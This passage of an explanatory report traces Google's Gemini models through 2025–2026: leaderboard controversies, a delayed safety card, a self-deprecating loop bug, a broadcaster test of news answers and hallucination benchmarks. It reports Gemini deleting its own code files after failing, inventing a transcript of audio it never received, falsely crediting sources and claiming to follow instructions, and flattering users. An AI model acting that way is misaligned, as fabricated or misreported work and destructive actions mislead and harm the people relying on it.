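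The third objection misses the point, because nobody claimed that identical models differ in quality. The criticism is that they can get different scores by chance, which benefits a company that may hide the lower one. The dispute over open models is mostly about definitions. Singh and colleagues give 8.9% to fully open-source models and another 29.7% to models whose weights people can download under more restrictive licences. The two shares add up to 38.6%, close to LMArena's figure.

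Both sides had an interest in the outcome. Cohere's models ranked well below Google's, and LMArena relied on big companies for the models that drew visitors to its site. To their credit, the critics disclosed their data sources and the weaknesses of their method at length.

LMArena did change some rules. It had promised to mark a score as provisional if a company tested more than ten models in parallel, but the rules it later adopted go further. Under Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, dated 30 April 2026, any model that companies tested anonymously has a preliminary score until enough people have voted on it after its release. This is the right way to correct scores inflated by luck, because a variant's earlier luck doesn't affect the new votes. The site also keeps a public list of retired models. Singh and colleagues had found 205 models that it had quietly stopped showing,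 when only 47 were officially retired. A company that gets an early place on the ranking must confirm in writing that it will release the same model, which should prevent a repeat of what happened with Llama 4.

LMArena did not meet the critics' main demand, which was to publish every score and limit each company to a few variants, for example three at a time. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, in the version in force in October 2026, still lets companies test several variants, get the results privately and withdraw a model before the test ends. LMArena also still gives companies conversations from these tests to help improve their models. So a company can no longer benefit much from luck, but it can still tailor a model to voters' preferences.

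Companies kept citing the ranking in announcements, but its reputation among researchers worsened. *The Leaderboard Illusion* later appeared at NeurIPS, a major machine learning conference, with an abstract that refers to Meta only as "one provider". In October 2026, *Why machines will still not rule the world* drew on it to argue that such rankings measure how persuasive answers are to typical users, rather than performance on long and consequential tasks. That seems right about long tasks, which voters rarely see through to the end, but it is too harsh as a general verdict. Voters can often tell when an answer is wrong, and a model that was only persuasive would struggle to lead on mathematics and coding questions. Composite indexes don't depend on voters' taste, but they have other problems.

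Gemini 2.5 Pro's first place was good evidence that people liked its answers to short questions slightly more than any other model's. It also did well on tests with definite right answers, where an appealing style doesn't raise the score. Together, these results make a much better case for the model than the ranking alone.

### The late model card

Google had promised to publish safety information with its strongest models, but it released 2.5 Pro without any. It did not provide a model card, which should include safety tests and known risks. Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, listed three commitments that seemed to require a model card. At the White House in July 2023, Google agreed to publish reports on all major public releases more powerful than the current state of the art. It made similar pledges under a G7 code of conduct that October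 and at a summit in Seoul in May 2024.

Google told Fortune on 2 April that it had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming". Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) is six pages long and dated 16 April, three weeks after the launch. In it, Google promises a detailed technical report once the 2.5 series is generally available.

Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a think tank in Washington, called the card "meager". He noted that it lacked important results, such as those from attempts to trick the model into giving instructions for biological weapons. He suspected that Google hadn't finished its safety testing, but allowed that it might have finished and be holding the results back until a full release. Kahn and Nolan (2025) reported in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* that Google called any suggestion that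 it had broken its commitments "inaccurate".

Google defended releasing 2.5 Pro without a safety report by pointing to the labels "experimental" and "preview". A company can reasonably learn from a limited release and write its report afterwards, but paying subscribers could choose the model in the Gemini app from the first day, and Google was advertising it as its most intelligent yet. The White House pledge applied to models that beat the state of the art, as Google said 2.5 Pro did. Google could hardly claim first place for the model and also treat it as too unfinished to need a safety report. It had called Bard an "experiment" two years earlier, which similarly lowered the standard it had to meet.

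A longer report appeared in late June, but in August 60 British politicians still signed an open letter from the campaign group PauseAI that accused Google DeepMind of "a troubling breach of trust". They also objected that Google would not confirm whether government agencies had tested the model. A spokesperson then told Fortune, five months after the model's release, that the UK's AI Security Institute and other outside testers had examined Gemini 2.5, according to Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*.

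Other companies were doing much the same. OpenAI had published its report on Deep Research, a tool for long searches, weeks after launch, and published none for GPT-4.1 because it did not consider that a frontier model. Google's delay meant that outsiders could not check its assurances while people were deciding whether to use 2.5 Pro, though a late report does not mean that a model is dangerous. Google seems to have taken the criticism seriously, because Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page gives the date for Gemini 3 Pro as 18 November 2025, the day the model came out.

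### "I am a disgrace"

In June 2025 a user on X posted a screenshot in which Gemini, after failing at a programming task, called itself a fool and wrote that it had made too many mistakes to be trusted. Gemini then deleted the code files it had created, according to Engadget's *Google is fixing a bug*. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1173* records similar reports until early August. The most famous report came from a Reddit user who had left Gemini to look for a bug in some code. Gemini called itself a disgrace to its profession, its species and "all possible and impossible universes", then repeated "I am a disgrace" 86 times, according to PC Gamer's *Google's Gemini AI tells a Redditor it's cautiously optimistic*.

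Logan Kilpatrick, a product manager at Google, replied on 7 August that this was an "annoying infinite looping bug" and that Google was working on a fix. He joked that Gemini's day was not going so badly. Google DeepMind added that the bug affected less than 1% of Gemini's traffic and that the company had already released updates to reduce it, according to Windows Central's *Google Gemini calls itself a disgrace to coders*. Because Gemini has hundreds of millions of users, "less than 1%" could still mean a great many conversations.

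Language models are known to get stuck in loops. A model predicts the next words from the text so far, so once it has written the same sentence several times, writing it again becomes more and more likely. This explains the 86 repetitions quite well, but not why Gemini repeated an insult to itself instead of a line of code, or why the self-criticism began before the loop.

Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders (2026), in *Gemma Needs Help*, found that the tone recurred in tests. They gave nine models from seven families tasks that included number puzzles with no solution, and rejected every answer. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, then rated the frustration in about 4,000 replies per model from 0 to 10. More than 70% of the longest conversations with Gemma, Google's downloadable relative of Gemini, reached 5 or higher, compared with fewer than 1% for any model from outside Google. Gemini 2.5 Flash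 also had raised scores, and in one reply it apologised for its "persistent and frankly astounding inability to solve this puzzle". Gemma's replies sometimes collapsed into gibberish, but those of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro did not.

Gemma's use of such language appears to come from post-training, the stage at which a developer turns a program that continues text into an assistant. Before this stage, Gemma was no more prone to it than two rival models, Qwen and OLMo. Post-training reduced it in the rivals but increased it in Gemma. Soligo and colleagues largely removed it by training Gemma on 280 pairs of replies, each with a calm and a frustrated answer to the same puzzle, to prefer the calm one. The share of highly frustrated replies fell from 35% to 0.3%, and Gemma's scores on tests of mathematics and reasoning did not drop.

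Two of the three researchers work at Anthropic, a competitor, and the third was on a fellowship there. The judge was a Claude model, which might have favoured the tone of other Claude models, but when GPT-5-mini rescored a sample of 260 replies, its scores mostly matched. The larger limitation is that nobody outside Google can examine Gemini's training in the same way. A shared feature of how Google trains its assistants would explain why both families do it, but this is only an inference. If it is right, the word "bug" understated a tendency that Google had unintentionally trained into its models.

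None of this shows that Gemini suffers. Programmers need to know whether the model keeps working after a few failed attempts, and SWE-Bench and LMArena scores provide little information about that. A benchmark task counts as failed whether the model simply stops or deletes the files first.

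## October 2025: a test of news answers in which Gemini came last

Journalists rated Gemini the worst of four AI assistants in a test run by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters. Seven months earlier, LMArena's voters had ranked Gemini 2.5 Pro first. According to the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 76% of Gemini's answers to questions about the news had at least one significant issue, compared with 45% of answers from all four assistants combined. Most of Gemini's problems were with its sources, and it was about as accurate as the others.

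### How journalists graded the answers

Twenty-two broadcasters from 18 countries took part, in 14 languages. Each asked the same 30 questions, which came from audience searches, such as "Who is the Pope?" and "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?" The Finnish broadcaster Yle asked them in both Finnish and Swedish, which made 23 sets of questions and 2,760 possible answers. Journalists graded 2,709 of these answers, as well as 353 answers to local questions, which are not included in the headline percentages.

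The broadcasters collected the answers between 24 May and 10 June 2025 from the free versions of ChatGPT, Microsoft's Copilot, Perplexity and Gemini, on their default settings. ChatGPT used GPT-4o, and Gemini used 2.5 Flash rather than 2.5 Pro. Every question began with a request such as "Use NPR sources where possible". Broadcasters that normally block AI companies from their websites lifted the blocks for the test.

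The 271 journalists did not know which assistant had written which answer. They graded each answer on its accuracy, its sourcing, whether it separated opinion from fact, whether it added opinions that a reader might attribute to the broadcaster, and whether it gave enough context. They rated each point as having no issues, some issues or significant issues. An inaccuracy was significant if it "could materially mislead the reader". An answer without a link to any specific page automatically had a significant sourcing issue. The 45% were the answers with at least one significant issue of any kind.

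This test can be used to estimate an error rate, unlike the screenshots of AI Overviews from 2024. The EBU did not choose its questions to provoke mistakes.

### Poor sourcing, average accuracy

The published counts bear out the headline figures. These are the shares of answers with a significant issue, by assistant:

| | Gemini | ChatGPT | Copilot | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any issue | 76% | 36% | 37% | 30% |
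| Sourcing | 72% | 24% | 15% | 15% |
| Accuracy, apart from quotations | 14% | 20% | 18% | 16% |
| Quotations (only answers that had any) | 20% | 11% | 4% | 11% |
| Context | 13% | 10% | 23% | 10% |

Without Gemini, the overall figure would have been about 34% instead of 45%.

Gemini had the fewest significant factual errors, in 94 of 675 answers. Its lead over Perplexity could easily be due to chance, and it made more small mistakes. Journalists found 48% of Gemini's answers completely accurate, compared with 54% of Perplexity's, 53% of Copilot's and 47% of ChatGPT's. Gemini was the worst at quoting people. When the EBU combined facts and quotations, all four assistants had significant issues in 18% to 22% of their answers.

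The 45% includes correct answers that had no link, but many people read it as a rate of falsehood. Even DW, the German international broadcaster, which took part in the study, reported that the assistants misrepresent news content 45% of the time. Among answers that drew on a participating broadcaster's content, 15% seriously misreported it.

Gemini gave no link to a specific page in 42% of its answers. In 54%, it made claims about its sources that were wrong or impossible to check, typically by attributing information to a broadcaster that it did not link to. No other assistant made such claims in more than 4% of its answers.

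The automatic penalty for missing links does not explain Gemini's last place. If graders had excused every answer without a link, about 200 of Gemini's 675 answers (30%) would still have had a significant sourcing issue, a larger share than any rival had with the penalty included.

### Three of Gemini's answers

The Canadian broadcaster CBC asked Gemini how the recent Los Angeles fires had started. Gemini replied that "CBC News emphasizes" the role of human-caused climate change, and introduced a list of causes as "according to CBC News". Its five links all led to other sites, including NPR, PBS and Britannica, and the only source CBC's journalists could find for the statements in their own coverage was interviews with experts. A reader might still have got a reasonable idea of the fires. The harm was mostly to CBC, because Gemini presented it as holding a view that it had at most reported.

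The second answer was worse for the reader. RTP, the Portuguese broadcaster, asked why NASA astronauts had been stuck in space. "This is a misconception," Gemini answered, and it suggested that films or misinformation might have confused the user. In fact, Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams had spent just over nine months on the International Space Station instead of eight days because their spacecraft malfunctioned. Gemini gave Yle a similar answer. It gave RTP no sources and may not have searched the web, like the Gemini 3 that later denied it was 2025. If so, the lack of a search caused the error, and a stronger model without search might have made it too.

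Radio France asked Gemini whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute. Gemini relied on a satirical radio segment, repeated a lewd joke from it as fact, and altered one of its lines. The link it gave led to a video from The Telegraph, a British newspaper, which contained none of this. Google's software had made a similar mistake a year earlier, when it used a joke as a source and advised putting glue on pizza.

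All three answers count the same in the 76%, although most people would mind the second far more than the first.

### Compared with December 2024

The BBC had run a smaller test on its own and published it in February 2025. On 5 and 6 December 2024 it asked the same four assistants 100 questions, and 45 journalists reviewed 362 answers and found significant issues in 51% of them. Gemini did worst on accuracy, with significant accuracy issues in 46% of its answers. For example, it wrote that Britain's National Health Service recommends quitting smoking by methods other than vaping, but the service does recommend vaping as a way to quit. Asked whether Lucy Letby, a nurse convicted of murdering seven babies, was innocent, it concluded that this was "up to each individual to decide". Ten months earlier, it had similarly refused to choose between Musk and Hitler.

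In the second study the EBU compared the BBC's own results from the two rounds. These are Gemini's:

| Gemini's answers to the BBC | December 2024 | May and June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Significant issues with accuracy | 46% | 25% |
| Significant issues with context | 36% | 5% |
| Significant issues with sourcing | over 45% | 47% |
| Refusals | 12 | 0 |

Gemini improved more than any other assistant on accuracy and context, but not at all on sourcing. The samples are small, with about 72 graded answers in the first round and 60 in the second, so chance could shift either accuracy figure by about 11 points. The second-round questions were also probably easier, because the EBU had to choose them further ahead and so included fewer developing stories. But ChatGPT and Perplexity did not become more accurate on those questions, which suggests that most of Gemini's improvement was real. The improvement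 is more impressive because Gemini had also stopped refusing to answer, and most of its earlier refusals were on questions that named prominent politicians.

Gemini was also at a disadvantage in the first round, when the BBC tested its "Standard" version against ChatGPT Enterprise, Copilot Pro and Perplexity Pro. In the second round all the assistants were free versions and Gemini still came last, so the difference in subscriptions can't be the main explanation.

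The BBC's figures also suggest that Gemini gave English speakers better answers than it gave most participants. Gemini's answers had sourcing issues 47% of the time at the BBC and 72% of the time across all the broadcasters. In the second round, only one answer to the BBC from any assistant lacked a link, and answers in English generally lacked links less often than those in other languages. Since 19 of the 23 sets of questions were in other languages, the 76% probably overstates how often a user in Britain or the United States would have seen problems.

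### Was the test fair to Gemini?

The journalists tested the free default versions, which are what most people use. Google could fairly object that this left out its best model, but it left out OpenAI's too. Testing 2.5 Pro would have made the results more useful to subscribers but less relevant to everyone else.

The graders worked for organisations with a stake in the result. Public broadcasters want more control over how AI companies use their work, and the EBU used the findings to press regulators to act. Journalists may well be stricter about attribution than other readers, especially when an answer attributes something to their employer. This could have raised the rates for all four assistants. It is a much weaker explanation for Gemini coming last, because the graders didn't know which assistant they were reading and their employers have grievances against several AI companies. Canada's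 public broadcaster, for example, is suing OpenAI.

A better objection is that the questions began by asking for a particular broadcaster's sources. The EBU itself suspects that Gemini responded to this request only by writing "according to Yle", without finding anything from Yle. Ordinary users seldom phrase questions that way, so Gemini probably made fewer false attributions in everyday use than the 54% suggests. Falsely claiming to have followed an instruction is still a serious fault, and the other three assistants got the same instruction.

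The test also gave weight to links. When the Dutch broadcaster NOS asked whether Turkey is in the EU, Gemini replied that such a widely known fact did not need a link to NOS. The EBU cites this as overconfidence, which seems harsh for a fact that anyone can confirm in seconds. But a reader given an earthquake's death toll without a source can't tell whether the figure is current. Links matter most for news because the right answer keeps changing. In late May, five weeks after Pope Francis died, Gemini, ChatGPT and Copilot each told at least one broadcaster that he was still pope.

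The tested model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, was still in use when the study came out. On 16 October 2025 it was still the default for free Gemini users, whereas ChatGPT had moved on to GPT-5. Gemini 3 Flash replaced 2.5 Flash in the app two months later.

### Google's response and the tests of 2026

Google did not publicly dispute the findings. Reuters asked for comment, but its report, published by The News as *AI assistants distort news in nearly half their responses, EBU–BBC study finds*, included only an earlier statement from Google's website that Gemini welcomes feedback. So Google has not explained why Gemini cited sources so much worse than its rivals did, which is odd for a company that runs the world's largest search engine.

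The EBU (2025) wanted to continue the research on a rolling basis, but no second international round seems to have followed. When the EBU called for new rules on AI in July 2026, Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still cited the October 2025 figures.

The closest thing to a successor to the EBU's study is *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, by the British fact-checking charity Full Fact. Its staff asked leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks in 2026. The chatbots answered many of them reliably, and none repeated the central falsehood behind the more sensitive political questions. Some presented outdated information as current, or gave a rule that applies in one part of the United Kingdom as if it applied everywhere. Repeating the questions daily improves on the EBU's method, because a chatbot can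 give a wrong answer one day and a right one the next. But the questions and criteria are different, so the results can't show whether Gemini's 76% has fallen.

NPR and NewsGuard ran a narrower test, turning false stories from China, Iran and Russia into 30 questions for six chatbots and four search engines. According to Abu-Fadel (2026), in *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds*, one question was why Ukraine had bombed a Kyiv monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. Huo (2026) reported for NPR, in *AI chatbots may be better than search engines*, that the chatbots mostly debunked the stories and did better than the search engines, while the AI summaries above search results did worse. That is encouraging for chatbots but less so for products like Google's AI Overviews, which the EBU had left out of its test because they often did not appear for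 its questions. But a chatbot can reject a false premise and still attribute the correction to the wrong newspaper.

Gemini's current rank on news is unknown because nobody seems to have repeated the EBU's test. Google has replaced the free model several times since the test, and the newer versions may well cite sources better.

### First with voters, last with journalists

Gemini ranked first on LMArena and last in this test, but the two rankings cover different products. LMArena's voters preferred the model 2.5 Pro, while the journalists graded an assistant that ran on 2.5 Flash and had to decide whether to search, which pages to use and how to link to them. A model can write excellent answers even if the software around it handles links badly. Gemini's sources sometimes appeared as links and sometimes only as names, which suggests that poor link handling was part of the problem.

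Even the same product would probably have scored differently on the two tests. The answer about the Los Angeles fires was clear and well organised, but it falsely credited CBC, a respected broadcaster. A voter comparing it with a plainer answer might well have chosen it, and the credit to CBC would have helped. The journalists marked it down for the false credit, which they had time to discover because they could spend several hours checking a single answer.

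Only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links, according to *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026), and the share who compare the linked page with the answer must be smaller. A company that improves its models by watching what users prefer will therefore learn little about bad citations. Benchmarks that score only the final answer, such as AA-Omniscience, would not reveal them either.

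## November 2025 to April 2026: Gemini 3 and 3.1 lead the tests while users call them unreliable

Google released Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November 2025, a month after public broadcasters published the test in which Gemini came last. The new model came first in most of the rankings people were following. In the launch post, Pichai and the leaders of Google DeepMind reported 1,501 points on LMArena, where Gemini 2.5 Pro had led for over six months, and 91.9% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The model scored 37.5% on Humanity's Last Exam without tools. The Algorithmic Bridge's *Google Gemini 3 Is the Best Model Ever* compares this with 26.5% for OpenAI's GPT-5.1.

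Artificial Analysis, a company that tests language models, had access before the release and got almost the same result. Its report *Gemini 3 Pro* (2025) gives the model a score of 37% on Humanity's Last Exam, more than 10 points above the previous best. It also puts Gemini three points ahead of GPT-5.1 on the company's Intelligence Index, which no Google model had led before. Gemini came first in five of the index's ten tests. GPT-5.1 stayed ahead in competition mathematics, following instructions and reasoning about long documents.

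Repairing software remained Anthropic's strength. Google reported 76.2% on SWE-Bench Verified, and Claude Opus 4.5 reached 80.9% six days later, according to VentureBeat.

### Praise, and a "code red" at OpenAI

Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes the newsletter One Useful Thing, gave Gemini 3 a folder of his research files on crowdfunding, most about ten years old and badly labelled. He asked it to clean up the data and then write an original paper, without suggesting a topic. He reports in *Three Years from GPT-3 to Gemini 3* (2025) that the model wrote a 14-page paper and devised its own measure of how unusual a crowdfunding idea was. He thought some of the statistics needed work and some of the theory went further than the evidence, faults he compared to a graduate student's. He spotted no hallucinations in a separate project he had given the model.

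Karpathy, who had needed a while to convince the model that it was 2025, also ranked it among the best. But he warned against trusting public benchmarks, because a team under pressure can train on material very close to the test questions. He wanted to see results from the private tests that many companies and individuals now keep.

On 1 December Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, sent staff a memo declaring a "code red". He called for a "surge" of work on ChatGPT and delayed other projects, including agents and advertising, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025). Fortune linked the memo to Gemini 3 as well as to Anthropic and Meta, and noted that Google had declared its own code red over ChatGPT three years earlier.

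The memo is good evidence that OpenAI now took Google seriously as a competitor, but much weaker evidence that Gemini 3 was the better model. Altman wanted improvements in speed, reliability and personalisation, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman reportedly declares ‘code red’* (2025), and these depend on the whole assistant, not just the model. He also told staff that a reasoning model due that month was "ahead of Gemini 3" in OpenAI's own tests, as ACS's *OpenAI issues code red as rivals threaten ChatGPT* reports. ChatGPT still had the larger audience, with more than 800 million users a week against Gemini's 650 million a month. Google's monthly figure includes people who don't use Gemini every week, so the comparison understates ChatGPT's lead.

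### How the Intelligence Index works, and how it changed

Artificial Analysis runs every test in its index itself, in English and through the API. The company ran the full index more than ten times on some models and estimates that its scores are accurate to within about 1%.

That margin covers only random variation between runs. The choice of tests can matter more, as became clear in January 2026, when Artificial Analysis released version 4.0 without three tests that the best models had nearly mastered: MMLU-Pro (general knowledge), AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) and LiveCodeBench (competition programming). Gemini 3 Pro had scored 90.1% on MMLU-Pro and about 97% on AIME 2025, which left little room to distinguish it from its rivals.

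Version 4.0 again has ten tests, in four categories that each count for a quarter of the score: agents, coding, scientific reasoning and general ability. These are the three new ones:

- GDPval-AA sets tasks from 44 occupations, such as preparing a spreadsheet or a slide presentation. Every model works in the same harness, with a command line and web access. A judge compares two models' results without knowing whose they are, and the outcomes become a rating like LMArena's.
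- CritPt consists of 71 unpublished research problems in physics.
- AA-Omniscience measures what a model knows and whether it guesses.

The harder tests lowered everybody's score, but not equally. Aigazine gives the scores from before the change, and The Decoder's *New Artificial Analysis benchmark* those from after it:

| Model | Before version 4.0 | Version 4.0 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 73 | 50 |
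| Claude Opus 4.5 | 70 | 49 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 73 | 48 |

Gemini went from three points ahead of Opus to one point behind, though neither model had changed. Two of the three tests that Artificial Analysis removed, MMLU-Pro and LiveCodeBench, were among the five that Gemini had led in November.

Gemini 3 Pro also did poorly on GDPval-AA. GPT-5.2 was rated 1,442 and Opus 4.5 1,403, while Gemini 3 Pro's rating was probably around 1,200, judging by what Artificial Analysis wrote about its successor. By the usual formula for such ratings, GPT-5.2 would win about four in five comparisons against a model rated 1,200. Gemini 3 Pro itself judged the comparisons, according to *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index*, an article from Andrew Ng's company DeepLearning.AI that discloses Ng's investment in Artificial Analysis. Any bias the judge had towards its own style was not enough to close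 the gap.

The change of tests seems fair to Google, because models were already scoring close to the maximum on the old ones and a Google model led the new version within seven weeks. The three leading models were probably about level in January, so anyone choosing between them would do better to look at the test category closest to their own work.

### Knowing a lot and seldom admitting ignorance

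In its launch post, Google reported that Gemini 3 Pro scored 72.1% on the factual questions of SimpleQA Verified, and claimed, based on the model's results, that it could solve problems "with a high degree of reliability". A score like that shows that a model can answer many factual questions correctly, but not how it responds when it can't.

Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) designed *AA-Omniscience* to measure both. They had a program write 6,000 questions from authoritative sources in fields such as law, health and software, and filtered out any that were ambiguous or too easy. In one, the model must give the heating value of coal coke in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place. The right answer is 24.8, while 25 counts as partly correct and 28.0 as wrong. The models have no search or other tools. They can also say that they aren't certain, and are told that declining is better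 than getting an answer wrong.

With c correct answers, p partly correct ones, i incorrect ones and a abstentions, the three measures are:

Accuracy = c/(c + p + i + a)

Hallucination rate = i/(p + i + a)

Omniscience Index = 100 × (c − i)/(c + p + i + a)

The index is the percentage of questions answered correctly minus the percentage answered wrong. It runs from −100 to 100, and declined questions count as zero. A model that declined every question would score zero, which would have placed it fourth among the 36 models in the first round of tests.

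Gemini 3 Pro got 54% right and had a hallucination rate of 88%. The rate applies only to the 46% that it did not get right, so 0.46 × 0.88, or about 40% of all its answers, were wrong. Subtracting 40 from 54 gives an index of about 14, and the published figure, from unrounded numbers, is 13. The same arithmetic works for other models. The rows below show what happens on average to 100 questions:

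| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 54 | 40 | 6 | 13 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 43 | 33 | 24 | 10 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16 | 22 | 62 | −6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 53 | 24 | 23 | 30 |

Gemini 3 Pro led the index because it answered many more questions correctly than the other models, but it hardly ever declined to answer when it didn't have the answer. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* points out that the model's hallucination rate was no better than Gemini 2.5 Pro's. Artificial Analysis has found that accuracy on this test rises with a model's size, although size does not reduce guessing in the same way. It suspects that Gemini 3 Pro is much larger than its competitors.

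People often misread the 88%. Even the DeepLearning.AI article defines the rate as wrong answers divided by all answers, which can't be correct because Gemini answered 54% of the questions correctly. Gemini's answers to these questions were no less trustworthy than Opus 4.5's. Of the answers that were either right or wrong, about 57% were right for each model, but Opus declined to answer more often.

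The Intelligence Index gives 6.25% of its weight to accuracy and another 6.25% to avoiding hallucination, instead of using the Omniscience Index. If the second part is 100 minus the hallucination rate, Gemini 3 Pro earned (54 + 12) × 0.0625, or 4.1 points, and Opus 4.5 earned (43 + 42) × 0.0625, or 5.3. Gemini beat Opus on the Omniscience Index, but the same questions earned it 1.2 points fewer than Opus in the Intelligence Index, which is more than the gap between their total scores in January.

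For everyday use, the hallucination rate matters less than it may seem. Jackson and colleagues chose questions that only an expert could answer, and they warn that their classification of models may not hold for easier ones. If Gemini answered 95 of 100 ordinary questions correctly and gave wrong answers to 88% of the rest, it would make about 4.4 mistakes. A rival that answered 92 correctly and gave wrong answers to 58% of the rest would make about 4.6. An assistant with search can also look up much of the information its model lacks, but only if it uses the search tool.

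The result matters more to someone with an obscure question about a drug interaction or a point of tax law. Gemini 3 Pro will probably give a definite answer whether or not it has the information, so the answer's confidence doesn't help them decide whether to check it. The test doesn't measure how often Gemini misquotes documents, invents the contents of files or reports searches it never ran, which were among users' complaints.

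### Complaints about Gemini 3 Pro

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, collected dozens of reactions in the first week. In *Gemini 3 Pro Is a Vast Intelligence With No Spine* (2025), he accepts that the benchmark gains were real and that Google had not cherry-picked them, but he calls hallucinations "the central problem" with the model. He thinks Google had trained it so hard to produce a winning answer that, when it had no good answer to a question, it would answer a slightly different one or make something up. The title comes from a conversation in which a user accused Gemini of flattery and Gemini agreed.

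Several of the reports concern invented work. Ed Hendel asked for a transcript of an audio file and got one of a conversation that never took place. When he challenged it, Gemini said it couldn't read audio files. The model can take audio as input, so the software he was using may have failed to pass the file on. The invention was still the model's fault, since it could have said there was nothing to transcribe.

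Alice Blair, who writes about recent events in AI, had Gemini edit a newsletter. The summary of its reasoning showed that it treated November 2025 as an imaginary future and GPT-5 as an imaginary product, but it returned the edits without mentioning this. She suspects that Google trained the model on so many tests that it now treats ordinary requests as tests too. This is possible but hard to check from outside Google.

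Private tests at Elicit, a company whose software searches and summarises research papers, are better evidence because they include a comparison. Its co-founder Andreas Stuhlmüller said Gemini seemed to be "sacrificing calibration & carefulness in exchange for higher average accuracy". Gemini answered about 95% of questions about the content of papers correctly, against 90% for Elicit's existing system. But in 6% of cases it wrongly reported that the paper did not contain the answer, a mistake the existing system never made. Its answer to a question about hydrocortisone for septic shock mentioned two large trials that disagree but did not explain the disagreement. Elicit had tuned its own system for this work and used Gemini with little adjustment, so careful prompting might have reduced some of these problems.

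Other users had the opposite experience. Josh Jelin asked three assistants to cross-reference dozens of pages from a video game wiki. Claude ran out of time and ChatGPT hallucinated, while Gemini gave the right answer in seconds. Nathan Labenz, a podcast host, used Gemini to understand his son's cancer diagnosis and treatment. He praised its knowledge and its willingness to tell him he was wrong, but still checked its harder reasoning against GPT-5 Pro.

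Volunteered reactions like these can't give an error rate. But Mowshowitz gathers them for every major release, and he had not seen hallucination complaints this common for GPT-5, GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4 or Sonnet 4.5, which suggests they were more than the usual grumbling. He still made Gemini 3 Pro his default for most non-coding uses, and used Claude when he knew it could do the job.

Google's staff and its users also disagreed about flattery. Anca Dragan, who helps lead the final stages of Gemini's training, said her favourite thing about the model was that it told her what she needed to hear. But Stephen Bank reported that it had called his hobbyist code "world class". The two may have been using different versions of the product. In the Stanford tests the following spring, the smaller Gemini 3 Flash was far more sycophantic in the app than through the API.

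### Gemini 3.1 Pro

Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro on 19 February 2026, and it went straight to the top of version 4.0. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview* (2026) reports first place in six of the ten tests. *Gemini Takes the Lead*, also from DeepLearning.AI, gives the scores and what it cost to run each model through the index:

| Model | Index | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 57 | $892 |
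| Claude Opus 4.6 | 53 | $2,486 |
| GPT-5.2 | 51 | $2,304 |
| GLM-5 (Chinese, free to download) | 50 | $547 |

These scores are only for version 4.0 of the tests. Gemini 4 Argon scored 50 points in late 2026 on a later, harder version, described in Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, so its score does not mean it is weaker than 3.1 Pro.

The hallucination rate fell from 88% to 50%, while accuracy stayed about the same. Google had evidently trained the model to decline to answer more often, without teaching it many more facts. The hallucination rate has a weight of 6.25% in the Intelligence Index, so the 38-point fall added about 2.4 points, roughly a quarter of the gain over Gemini 3 Pro. Gemini 3.1 Pro would have led without those points.

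Tuning to familiar tests probably does not explain the rest. The model solved 18% of the unpublished physics problems in CritPt, twice as many as its predecessor and at least 5 points more than any rival. On ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles that each follow a new rule, it scored 77.1%, up from 31.1%. The ARC Prize organisation checked that result on unpublished puzzles.

Gemini was less impressive at office work. Its rating on GDPval-AA rose by more than 100 points to 1,316, but Claude Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 were still ahead. It came seventh in Arena's blind votes on coding. Google partly acknowledged the weakness at the launch, when its *Gemini 3.1 Pro* listed "ambitious agentic workflows" among the areas the company wanted to improve before ending the preview.

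Gemini 3.1 Pro led some tests of agentic tasks, so calling it weak at them in general is too sweeping. It came first on Terminal-Bench Hard, in which a model works through programming and data tasks on a command line. It also led APEX-Agents, a test of professional work from the recruitment company Mercor, with the best results in banking and consulting.

Despite its lower hallucination rate, 3.1 Pro verified only about a quarter of the statements in The Decoder's own fact-checking test, fewer than Gemini 3 Pro and far fewer than Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.2. The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* describes these as initial tests and gives no details of the method. The two results could be compatible, because a model that has learned to decline when unsure may also give up on claims that a more persistent model would look up.

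Mowshowitz did not write about the new model until March. His *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose* sums up the common reaction as "It's a Gemini model". Aldo Cortesi spent five hours with the model in Gemini CLI and found that it used tools and followed instructions better than before, but planned and wrote code less well than Claude or OpenAI's Codex. Another user said it quickly solved a problem that Opus 4.6 struggled with but then bungled the edits to the code, "like a genius who struggles with office work". Eleanor Berger's complaint was about Google's servers, not the model. She said that errors and usage limits had kept most people from doing any serious work with it in the first days.

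### A very good model in a poor app

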